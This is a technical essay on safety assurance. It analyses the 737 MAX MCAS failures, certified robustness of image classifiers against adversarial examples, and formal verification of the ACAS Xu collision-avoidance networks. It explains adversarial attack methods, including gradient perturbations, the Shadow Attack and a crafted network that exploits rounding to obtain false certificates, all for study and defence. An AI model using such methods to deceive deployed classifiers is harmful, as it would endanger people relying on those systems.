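### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds only, and each activation could tilt the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS near a stall at low speed, where the stabilizer has to move further for the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer could tilt at most 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations would have moved it to its limit.

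The Joint Authorities Technical Review compared Boeing's successive revisions of the MCAS requirements with the safety analyses. Revision C covered only high speeds, Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to update the analysis.

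The official accounts disagree about what Boeing tested in the simulator. According to NTSB, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator after the March 2016 change, and Boeing kept the hazard's classification. KNKT reports that Boeing simulated only the 0.6-degree movement and never the full 2.5 degrees. Both agree that the tests did not include the sensor failure. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single activation because they assumed that pilots would fully undo each movement before the next.

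The FAA was badly placed to notice any of this. Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of documents for the older 737. The FAA at first kept approval of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. About 1,500 people worked in that part of Boeing, and the FAA office overseeing them had 45. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

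### Two flights and the one before them

On Lion Air flight 610, a replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS activated once the flaps were up. The captain pulled back on the control column within two seconds, which normally stops nose-down movement of the stabilizer on a 737. Boeing had designed the 737 MAX so that this safeguard was disabled while MCAS was acting, because it would have stopped MCAS from working. The captain used the trim switches only after the stabilizer had been moving for ten seconds, two and a half times as long as Boeing had assumed.

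Each use of the switches also reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later if the reading was still high. The crew countered more than 20 activations in about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The pull needed on the column reached 103 pounds, above the certification limit of 75, and the crew could no longer hold the aircraft level.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft the evening before, with the same faulty sensor. They landed safely after switching off the stabilizer's electric motor, but it took them 12 MCAS activations and 3 minutes 40 seconds to find this solution. Neither crew knew about MCAS, because Boeing had removed it from the draft pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement.

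After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered operators to tell pilots to use the switches that cut off the stabilizer motor. Flight recorder data suggest that the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did so. But the stabilizer was still tilted nose-down, and they had to keep pulling back on the control column to stay level. The data also suggest that the motor was back on about half a minute before the crash, when MCAS acted again. Pilots knew more by then, but the assumption that they would return the aircraft to balanced flight was still false.

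### Did the software meet its requirements?

As far as the official reviews show, MCAS met its requirements. It moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so reaching its limit of 2.5 degrees would take 9.3 seconds, and the first activations on the two accident flights lasted 10 and 9 seconds. MCAS stopped at that limit and started again about five seconds after the pilots released the trim switches, as Boeing had specified. None of the reviews attributes the accidents to a coding error in MCAS, and a proof that the code met its requirements would probably have succeeded.

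The repairs to MCAS changed what the software is supposed to do. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) lists three changes: MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and always leaves pilots enough control to counter it with the column.

The aircraft's display software, by contrast, did not meet its requirements for one alert, as Boeing acknowledged in May 2019. An "AOA DISAGREE" message should have told pilots of any 737 MAX that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. Testing the requirement on an aircraft without the option would have exposed the mistake. KNKT found that the missing alert made it harder for the Lion Air crew and mechanics to diagnose the fault, but nobody can tell whether a working alert would have saved the aircraft.

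In the zoo turnstile scheme, the specification S was to tilt the nose down whenever the sensor reading was high. The assumptions W included a crew that would notice a false activation and undo it within seconds. S and W together implied the requirement R, that the crew could always keep control. W was false, and because the rule is to check assumptions first, the failure counts as a false environment assumption, as in Warsaw. Boeing could have tested the assumption about the crew before the first flight by putting ordinary airline pilots in a simulator that reproduced a failed sensor and all the alarms it triggers.

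Following DO-178C could not have revealed the mistake, because the standard takes the severity class as given. Boeing's documentation also made the mistake hard to see. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing could not trace all its requirements, and that it recorded assumptions in internal documents separate from its requirements database, with no obvious way to check that they stayed valid as the design changed. The panel's chairman wrote that compliance with every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety".

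### Overarching Properties

Some critics think the trouble with DO-178C is that it concentrates on whether software meets its requirements and gives little help with writing good ones. The software vendor Lynx reports that detractors call it "safety by checklist". Since 2015, an international group including NASA and the FAA has worked on an alternative that replaces the list of objectives with three properties, whose defining document is by Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*:

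- Intent: the behaviour that the designers have defined is correct and complete compared with the behaviour people want.
- Correctness: the implementation does what the designers defined, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

A maker would choose its own methods and write an argument that the product has all three properties. NASA (2022) teaches assessors a notation for such arguments and ways to judge them.

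Judging by the reviews, MCAS had correctness. Checking for innocuity wouldn't have exposed the fault, because the repeated activations were part of the defined behaviour. MCAS lacked intent, since nobody wanted software that could overpower the pilots because of one bad sensor. But Boeing believed that pilots would respond in time, and could have used that belief to argue persuasively for intent. Writing that argument would still have had an advantage, because the assumption about pilots would have been in the main argument, where an assessor could challenge it, instead of in an internal document.

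The properties are not yet widely used. *From Skepticism to Understanding* (2025) addresses five misconceptions that may be slowing their adoption, including that the properties are too abstract to be practical, that they apply only to aviation, and that they must fit checklist-based compliance.

### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

DO-178C remains in force, but the committees responsible for it are preparing changes. EUROCAE's *Report on plans for deliverables and future work* (2025) lists the documents in the DO-178C family that they plan to update. In June 2025 the FAA (2025) listed a possible revision of its guidance on the standard, connected with DO-395, a new document on commercial off-the-shelf software, open-source software and evidence from past use. A separate EUROCAE group is writing a simpler standard for lower-risk aircraft and set 30 September 2026 as the target date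 for publishing a draft.

These projects concern the software steps, but the 737 MAX assessment went wrong earlier, in assigning the severity class. The FAA amended its main rule on system safety assessment in 2024, as the international panel had urged, but how strictly the rule treats a failure still depends on the failure's severity class. The proposal closest to the pilots' problem is in EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2026), a set of changes to the rules for large aeroplanes that includes revised guidance on crew alerts.

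## Certified robustness of image classifiers

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assumes that a car has correctly located other road users, and the software that finds them in camera images usually contains a neural network. Nobody can prove that a network recognizes pedestrians or stop signs, because there is no formal specification of what they look like. Researchers have instead proved a narrower property, that a network gives the same answer for a given image and every image that differs only slightly from it.

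They chose this property because of adversarial examples, images altered so that a classifier (a program that labels images) gets them wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits two groups with independently discovering, around 2013, that the alteration can be too small for a person to see.

A simple classifier shows how such small changes can work. Suppose it computes a score from a 224×224 image by multiplying each of the 150,528 colour values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. The values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, called grey levels. If every value randomly goes up or down by one grey level, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.015. An attacker who knows the weights can instead raise every value with a positive weight by one grey level and lower all the others by one, so that the effects add up and the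 score moves by 5.9. For a neural network, the attacker computes the gradient of the score to find which way to change each value.

Many early defences worked only until somebody devised a stronger attack. Testing against known attacks cannot show that a defence will withstand new ones. Certified defences address this by proving that no perturbation within a specified set can change the classifier's prediction.

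### What a certificate covers

For an image x, a certified classifier gives a label and a certified radius R. The guarantee is:

If ‖x′ − x‖ < R, then x′ gets the same label as x.

The norm ‖x′ − x‖ measures the size of the change. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the colour values, so changing four values by 0.5 each gives a norm of 1.

Brau and colleagues point out that the guarantee is that the label is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has an unlimited radius because its label never changes. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a stated radius. On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, the "cat" classifier would score about 0.1%.

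### The randomized smoothing radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact radius for a method that works with any classifier. The method has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Label each copy with the original classifier, called the base classifier.
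3. Return the most common label, A.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets label A, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up, B. The certified radius is:

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number is less than z standard deviations above its mean. Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The proof considers an attacker who changes the image by δ, so that the noisy copies scatter around x + δ instead of x. The base classifier could be any function that fits the known p_A and p_B, so Cohen and colleagues work out the worst one:

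- The share of copies labelled A falls most if the base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and gives label A to everything on the near side. To produce p_A at x, this boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The attack moves the copies ‖δ‖ closer to it, so the share labelled A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
- By the same reasoning, the share labelled B can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).
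- A still wins if the first share is larger than the second, which means that Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives ‖δ‖ < R.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the certified radius R is about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because some classifier with the same probabilities changes its answer just beyond R.

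Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier uses a lower bound estimated from a sample. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 noisy copies per image and allowed each certificate a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is 0.9993, which limits R to about 3.2σ.

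Certifying one image with randomized smoothing usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network, according to Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. Certifying every image from a camera that takes 30 a second would need at least 300,000 runs a second. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that certified it but shipped the faster base classifier would have no guarantee.

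### Bound propagation and Lipschitz networks

Bound propagation starts with a range for each colour value and calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every value the network could produce. It is a form of abstract interpretation, which is also used on avionics software. If a neuron computes 2u − 3v, with u between 0.4 and 0.6 and v between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between −0.1 and 0.9. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, the label can't change within the starting ranges. The ranges grow quickly because the method ignores connections between values. For example, it would put u − u between −0.2 and 0.2, although the answer is always 0. Researchers therefore train networks to keep the ranges narrow, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that this interval method is at the core of all the best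 recent training methods of this kind.

The other main approach limits how fast the network's scores can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if changing the input by some amount changes the output by at most L times as much. The certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by L√2. For a network with L = 1 and top scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is about 0.35. Computing the radius takes a single run of the network, and the guarantee is deterministic.

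It is hard to get a small Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a safe upper bound, but ten layers that can each double a change give a bound of 1,024. Lipschitz networks avoid this by using layers whose constant is at most 1. On one small image, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary network's score gap fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24. Standard attention, the mechanism at the centre of most language models, has no Lipschitz constant.

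### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. The 2019 figures are from Cohen and colleagues and the 2025 figures from Hedayatnia and colleagues. The 2026 figures are for the strongest Lipschitz network, from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026).

| Radius | Smoothing, 2019 | Smoothing, 2025 | Lipschitz network, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Not listed | Not listed | 41.2% |
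| 0.5 | 49% | 74% | Not listed |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% | 22.4% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% | Not listed |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% | Not listed |

Much of the progress in smoothing came in 2022, when researchers began using a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to clean up each noisy copy before the base classifier labels it. This raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 to 59%. Hedayatnia and colleagues went further by training the classifier on the cases that the diffusion model cleans up worst. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their figures could be off by about nine points either way, and their improvement on the 2022 result is less certain than their improvement on the 2019 result.

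Lipschitz networks are much less accurate than smoothing on ImageNet, but Hu and colleagues found that their accuracy kept rising as the network grew to two billion parameters. The two approaches are closer on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 images in ten classes. The Lipschitz network certified 55.8% of images at a radius of 0.42, and smoothing certified 62.8% at 0.5.

Lin and colleagues report higher figures than standard smoothing achieves, with a fraction of the computation. They replace the noisy runs with a calculation that treats most of the network as linear near the image. The theorem needs a true lower bound on p_A, and an approximation can overstate p_A, so their figures don't belong in the same table as those from standard smoothing.

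### How far a radius of 1.16 reaches

A change with norm 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 image, alters each value by 0.003, or about three-quarters of a grey level. An attacker who alters values by 0.5 can change only five of them within the same norm, which is less than two pixels. The table compares the radius with some larger changes.

| Change | Norm | Multiple of 1.16 |
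|---|---|---|
| Every value brighter by one grey level | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| One black pixel turned white | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Whole image moved by one pixel, if neighbouring values differ by five grey levels | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| Every value in a 50×50 patch changed by 0.5 | 43 | 37 |

A classifier may well give the right label after all of these changes. The noise that smoothing adds at σ = 0.5 has a norm of about 194, and the classifier in the example still labels the image correctly 99% of the time. But random noise rarely points in the worst direction, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who searches for that direction outside the radius.

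Some changes that people hardly notice are very large when measured this way. Rotating the image by one degree moves pixels near its edge by about two pixels. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

### What attackers do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern. They divided attackers by how much freedom they have:

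- Indistinguishable change: the attacker gets an image and may change it only in ways that nobody can see.
- Content-preserving change: the attacker gets an image and may change it in any way that keeps its content.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may supply anything that looks genuine to a person.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may supply anything with a particular content, such as a malicious program that still works.
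- Unconstrained input: the attacker may supply anything.

A small certified radius fits only the first kind of attacker. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate the second with a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and tries to evade software that detects copyrighted video. Viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate obvious changes, so pirates crop the picture or film a television screen. Someone who puts a sticker on a traffic sign has similar freedom, because drivers are used to seeing stickers on signs.

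Later work on security supports this criticism. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how the usual rules applied to deployed systems. Apruzzese and colleagues, from universities and industry, summed up their view as "real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the team could not identify an attacker who had used gradients to craft a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on their finding for network intrusion detection, where the most practical attacks are simple changes that need no knowledge of the model.

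This evidence covers attacks that people have noticed, and subtle attacks are harder to notice. It also predates AI agents that can write a gradient attack for someone who lacks the skill. But an attacker who can succeed with a sticker has little reason to try anything harder.

### Certificates for wrong labels

An attacker can also move an image well outside its certified radius, to a point where the classifier assigns the wrong label with high confidence, and the altered image then gets its own certificate. Ghiasi and colleagues showed this with the Shadow Attack in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020). The attack makes large changes that are hard to see, and the classifier returns a wrong label with a large certified radius. The certificate is valid because nearby images do get the same wrong label.

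On a test set, researchers know the correct labels, so they can count a certified but wrong prediction as an error. Once a classifier is in use, nobody has the labels, so Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate can't show whether an image has been attacked. They also warn against sharing certificates outside the organization running the classifier, because an attacker who knows the certified radius can skip the region inside it, where no adversarial example exists. An attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) that uses the radius found the smallest adversarial changes 74% more often than comparable attacks.

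A larger certified radius isn't always better. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes small changes to images that altered the correct label, according to human judges, but provably did not alter the label given by certifiably robust classifiers. On MNIST, a collection of 28×28 images of handwritten digits, the best classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues has an average certified radius of 2.9, which is enough to turn eight black pixels white. Changing eight pixels may be enough to make a 1 look like a 7, and a classifier certified to that radius on the original image must still label it 1.

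The specification is wrong here because it requires the same label even when the image's content changes. For the sticker, the specification may be reasonable, but the certified property has little to do with the hazard.

### Rounding errors

Researchers have also found certificates that are false because the proofs use exact real numbers, while computers round. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks that exploit rounding, including attacks on smoothing, although the researchers knew of no certified classifier in actual use.

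Some false certificates come from the program that computes the radius. Tobler and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), built a toy network with extremely small weights that labels positive numbers one way and negative numbers another. An existing certifier rounded the network's Lipschitz constant to 0, which would mean no change to the input could affect the label. Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny with exact fractions, proved it correct, and got a small positive constant.

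The verified certifier could still issue false certificates, because the network itself rounds when it runs. Murray (2026) looked for such certificates in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* and, on three normally trained networks, found them only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search of the test images at the radii people use found none.

Murray then assumed that the attacker supplies the network. The altered MNIST network adds a million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the next. In exact arithmetic the two steps cancel, apart from a small side effect. In the network's 32-bit format, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the rounding errors become large compared with the scores. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius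 of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that radius that got a different label. The same change produced 204 false certificates on a collection of clothing images and 370 on CIFAR-10.

This is a false environment assumption, like the unlimited integers in textbook proofs of binary search. The risk is minor for a company that trains its own network but real for one that downloads a network from a stranger. Murray's remedy is a certifier that adds a bound on the rounding error, and it rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. Murray proved the method sound in Rocq, with AI tools writing much of the proof, but the program that runs is a separate, unproven Python version.

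### Certificates for patches and transformations

Researchers have responded to the criticism about stickers by certifying robustness to patches directly. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, masks part of the image and labels the rest, repeating this with the mask in enough positions to hide any patch of a given size at least once. If the labels disagree, it adds a second mask and accepts a dissenting label only if that label stays the same at every position of the second mask.

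If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, the defence returns the correct label whatever an attacker puts in the patch. The mask that hides the patch gives the correct label, and adding any second mask doesn't change it. If another first mask gives a wrong label, that label does change, because one of the second masks hides the patch. The proof places no limit on how much the values inside the patch change.

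*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a square patch placed anywhere in the image and covering 2% of its pixels, or about 32×32. *CertMask* (2025) tests patches of up to 3%, so the 50×50 patch in the earlier example, which covers 5%, is still larger than any patch it tests.

Results can be much worse on other images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that the original PatchCleanser, tested with two kinds of network, certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic signs against patches covering 2.4% of the image. The networks had not learned to recognize partly covered signs. Training them on masked images raised the figures to 53.5% and 60.0% and lowered accuracy on unaltered signs by at most 2.4 points. Each image requires 666 runs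 of the network, and the researchers tested only digital patches, not stickers on real signs.

Certified detection gives a weaker guarantee that is easier to get. The system must raise an alarm if a patch has changed the label, but it doesn't have to recover the correct one. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes a detector that could certify almost all the images it labelled correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover what a car should do after the alarm, which somebody still has to decide.

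Patch defences can also certify wrong answers. *MRCert* (2026) describes how an attacker can get such a certificate by adding a patch to an image that the defence mislabels when clean. It also presents a method for certifying images that may already contain a patch, the situation a deployed system faces.

Smoothing can cover other kinds of change if the noise is of the same kind. Suppose a classifier brightens or darkens the whole image by adding the same random amount to every value, with σ = 0.1. If p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, the formula certifies any uniform change in brightness up to 0.23, or 59 grey levels. That change has a norm of about 90, far beyond the earlier radius of 1.16, but the certificate covers only uniform changes in brightness. Rotations need a more complicated proof because the pixels have to be recalculated after each turn, so two small turns don't give exactly the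 same image as one large one. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites a 2021 method for such transformations. Certificates for text can be stated as a number of edits.

Each of these certificates covers one family of changes, and an attacker can choose a change outside it. For small changes to pixels, supporters of certification can reasonably answer that certified accuracy is a lower bound, since a classifier may resist many changes that nobody has certified. That answer doesn't help with the 50×50 patch. The 2025 smoothed classifiers can't certify anything beyond a radius of about 3.2, so the lower bound there is zero and gives no evidence of safety.

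Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can still improve security, but they worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will drop other precautions. An assessor can guard against this by listing what an attacker could do to the sign or the camera and checking which items a certificate covers. Matching the property to the hazard is easier when a network's inputs are a few physical quantities, as in the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

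## ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance neural network

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid mid-air collisions. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems that the FAA is developing. Another member, ACAS Xa, is a drop-in replacement for the warning system that airliners carry today, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026).

ACAS Xu has only seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, the direction it is flying, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they reach the same height, and the previous advisory. The hazard it is meant to prevent, two aircraft getting too close together, is easy to define, unlike the appearance of a stop sign. The system chooses from five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a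 second.

The designers first built a large lookup table containing a score for every advisory in every state. They calculated the scores by modeling encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) describes how neural networks can approximate the table in a thousandth of the space, and reports that they made the system safer in simulations. The version that researchers usually study has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Each network has 300 neurons and uses the other five inputs to compute five scores, one for each advisory. The system issues the advisory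 with the lowest score.

### The ten Reluplex properties

A network gives an answer for every state between the table's entries, so simulations cannot cover them all. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that proves properties of such networks and applied it to ACAS Xu.

Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. If the signs of all the totals were known, the network would reduce to linear equations, which the standard simplex method can handle. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of signs. Reluplex lets neurons' outputs temporarily violate the rule while it searches for a solution, then repairs them one at a time. It considers a neuron's two cases separately only after repairing it five times. Often, only about 10% of the neurons had to be split this way.

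For each property, Reluplex looks for an input that violates it. The property holds if no such input exists.

| Property | Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
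| 3 | Intruder close ahead, approaching | "Clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | Proved for 42 |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly | "Clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | Proved for 42 |
| 5 | Intruder very near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved for 1 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away | Clear of conflict | Proved for 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | No answer for 1 |
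| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | False for 1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | Proved for 1 |
| 10 | Distant intruder | Clear of conflict | Proved for 1 |

In full, property 3 is about these inputs:

- The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away.
- Its direction is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
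- Its heading differs from the aircraft's by at least 3.10 radians, where π would mean exactly opposite.
- The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

For all of them, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

This form suits the verifier because every condition is a linear inequality on an input or output, which the simplex method can handle. The property also concerns only one run of one network. It leaves out the aircraft's motion, which would bring in sines and cosines, and the advisory a second later, which may come from a different network.

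Property 3 also has little to do with avoiding a collision. The two aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting. If they are at the same height, a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. A turn towards the intruder would also satisfy the property. Property 5 covers intruders 250 to 400 feet away, but at the same height any distance under 500 feet already counts as a near mid-air collision. Properties 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10 mostly guard against unnecessary advice.

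### Collisions in the closed loop

The ten properties are open-loop, meaning that they describe a single output from a network. A closed-loop analysis includes the aircraft's motion. Every second, the advisory changes the aircraft's course, and its new position becomes part of the next input. Katz and colleagues had listed a proof that the networks' advice avoids collisions as future work.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted one. Their assumptions favoured the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys every advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. They count it as a collision if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally at the same height. Their method works backwards from there:

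1. Round positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees before they reach the networks. The networks then have a finite number of possible inputs, and the researchers can run them on each one.
2. Divide all the collision states into 1,267,200 small sets.
3. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. Run the networks there and keep only the states in which they give the advisory that leads to the collision.
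4. Repeat this until no states are left, which rules the collision out, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. In the second case, a path leads from an ordinary starting position to a collision.
5. Replay the path without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, use finer rounding and try again.

The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also happened without rounding. The table shows four such collisions, with speeds in feet per second.

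| Aircraft's speed | Intruder's speed | What happened | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system ordered a right turn as soon as the intruder came into range | 309 feet |
| 114 | 1,100 | The intruder came from behind, and the system turned the aircraft into its path | 254 feet |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft were at different heights at first, and the system kept ordering right turns | 498.5 feet |
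| 111 | 390 | The system switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision | 471 feet |

The second case is the most worrying because the system caused the collision. Based on the speeds and headings in Bak and Tran's trace, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet from the intruder if it had kept flying straight.

For the first case, Bak and Tran suggest giving the system a longer range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. But by the same kind of calculation, the aircraft would have stayed more than 2,500 feet apart if the system had advised a weak turn to the left instead of the right, which was already one of its advisories.

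The fourth case probably comes from the way the inputs represent angles. An intruder directly behind the aircraft can be at 180 or −180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. The advisory changed when the angle jumped from one to the other.

Bak and Tran did prove the system safe when they limited the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With finer rounding, they checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs, and the original networks don't.

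The collisions are rare. In random simulations under the same assumptions, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 in every 1.5 million encounters between aircraft at the same height, and about one in 20 million when the height difference was changing. Julian's finding that the networks improve safety can therefore be true, since a system can prevent many collisions and still cause a few. The simulations missed the more extreme cases. In 150 million encounters at the same height, no collision involved an intruder slower than 927 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 390 feet per second.

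Bak and Tran did not analyse the original table. Their title attributes the problem to the compression, but the table may give the same advice in these encounters, in which case the networks have copied it faithfully. Their method only requires running the controller on a list of rounded states, so someone could probably check by applying it to the table.

### Choosing properties because they are checkable

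All ten properties have a form that Reluplex can check, which is probably partly why Katz and colleagues chose them. Certified radii for image classifiers and proposals for proofs about advanced AI raise the same issue.

A good reason to start with properties that can be checked is that tools improve through use. Before Reluplex, dedicated verifiers had managed networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, and Reluplex needed 50 hours to prove property 6 for one network. The ten properties then became a standard benchmark. The yearly competition for neural network verifiers turns them into 186 problems, and in 2025 it allowed 116 seconds for each (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Other problems in the competition use a network with 138 million parameters. In 2026, second place went to a verifier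 that researchers at Stony Brook University had built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Partial assurance can also be useful, especially when a property fails. Simulations had already shown that one network disagreed with the table, and the counterexample to property 8 confirmed it. Katz and colleagues planned to remove the disagreement by retraining.

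Property 2 was false for 35 of the 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. If engineers can accept these violations, a proof of the property would not have told them much about safety either. Yet the property remained in the benchmark, and the original view that its violations were acceptable got lost. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) counts the violations to show how relevant such counts can be in a safety-critical setting, and finds that at least 2.35% of the inputs in the property's region violate it for one network.

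The argument from better tools also has a weakness in this case. Bak and Tran only ran the networks many times, without a neural network verifier, and somebody could have tried this in 2017. In a minute, their search found collisions that five years of faster open-loop proofs had not exposed. However, their approach works only for networks with few inputs, so larger networks may still need verifiers.

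*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) repeats, almost word for word, the 2017 claim that success on ACAS Xu indicates the technique's potential for real-world networks. This is a fair claim about the technique, since the proofs did scale, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about the aircraft, which the ten properties don't support.

### Checkable properties that imply safety

Proving an open-loop property can establish safety if somebody derived the property from the requirement, as Jackson and Zave did for the turnstile. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) takes this approach to vertical collision avoidance. Earlier researchers had proved that an aircraft stays safe indefinitely if its controller always chooses from a certain set of manoeuvres. A verifier can then check whether the network ever chooses a manoeuvre outside that set, without analysing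 the aircraft's motion again. This property has the same general form as property 3, but proving it would show that the network avoids collisions under the assumptions of the earlier proof.

Methods that simulate the aircraft's motion and the network together, using sets of possible states, accumulate approximation errors, so researchers usually apply them to limited periods and small sets of starting states. One such analysis of a simpler system related to ACAS Xu took 227 hours of processor time for a single pair of speeds. Bak and Tran's method took about a minute for the same speeds.

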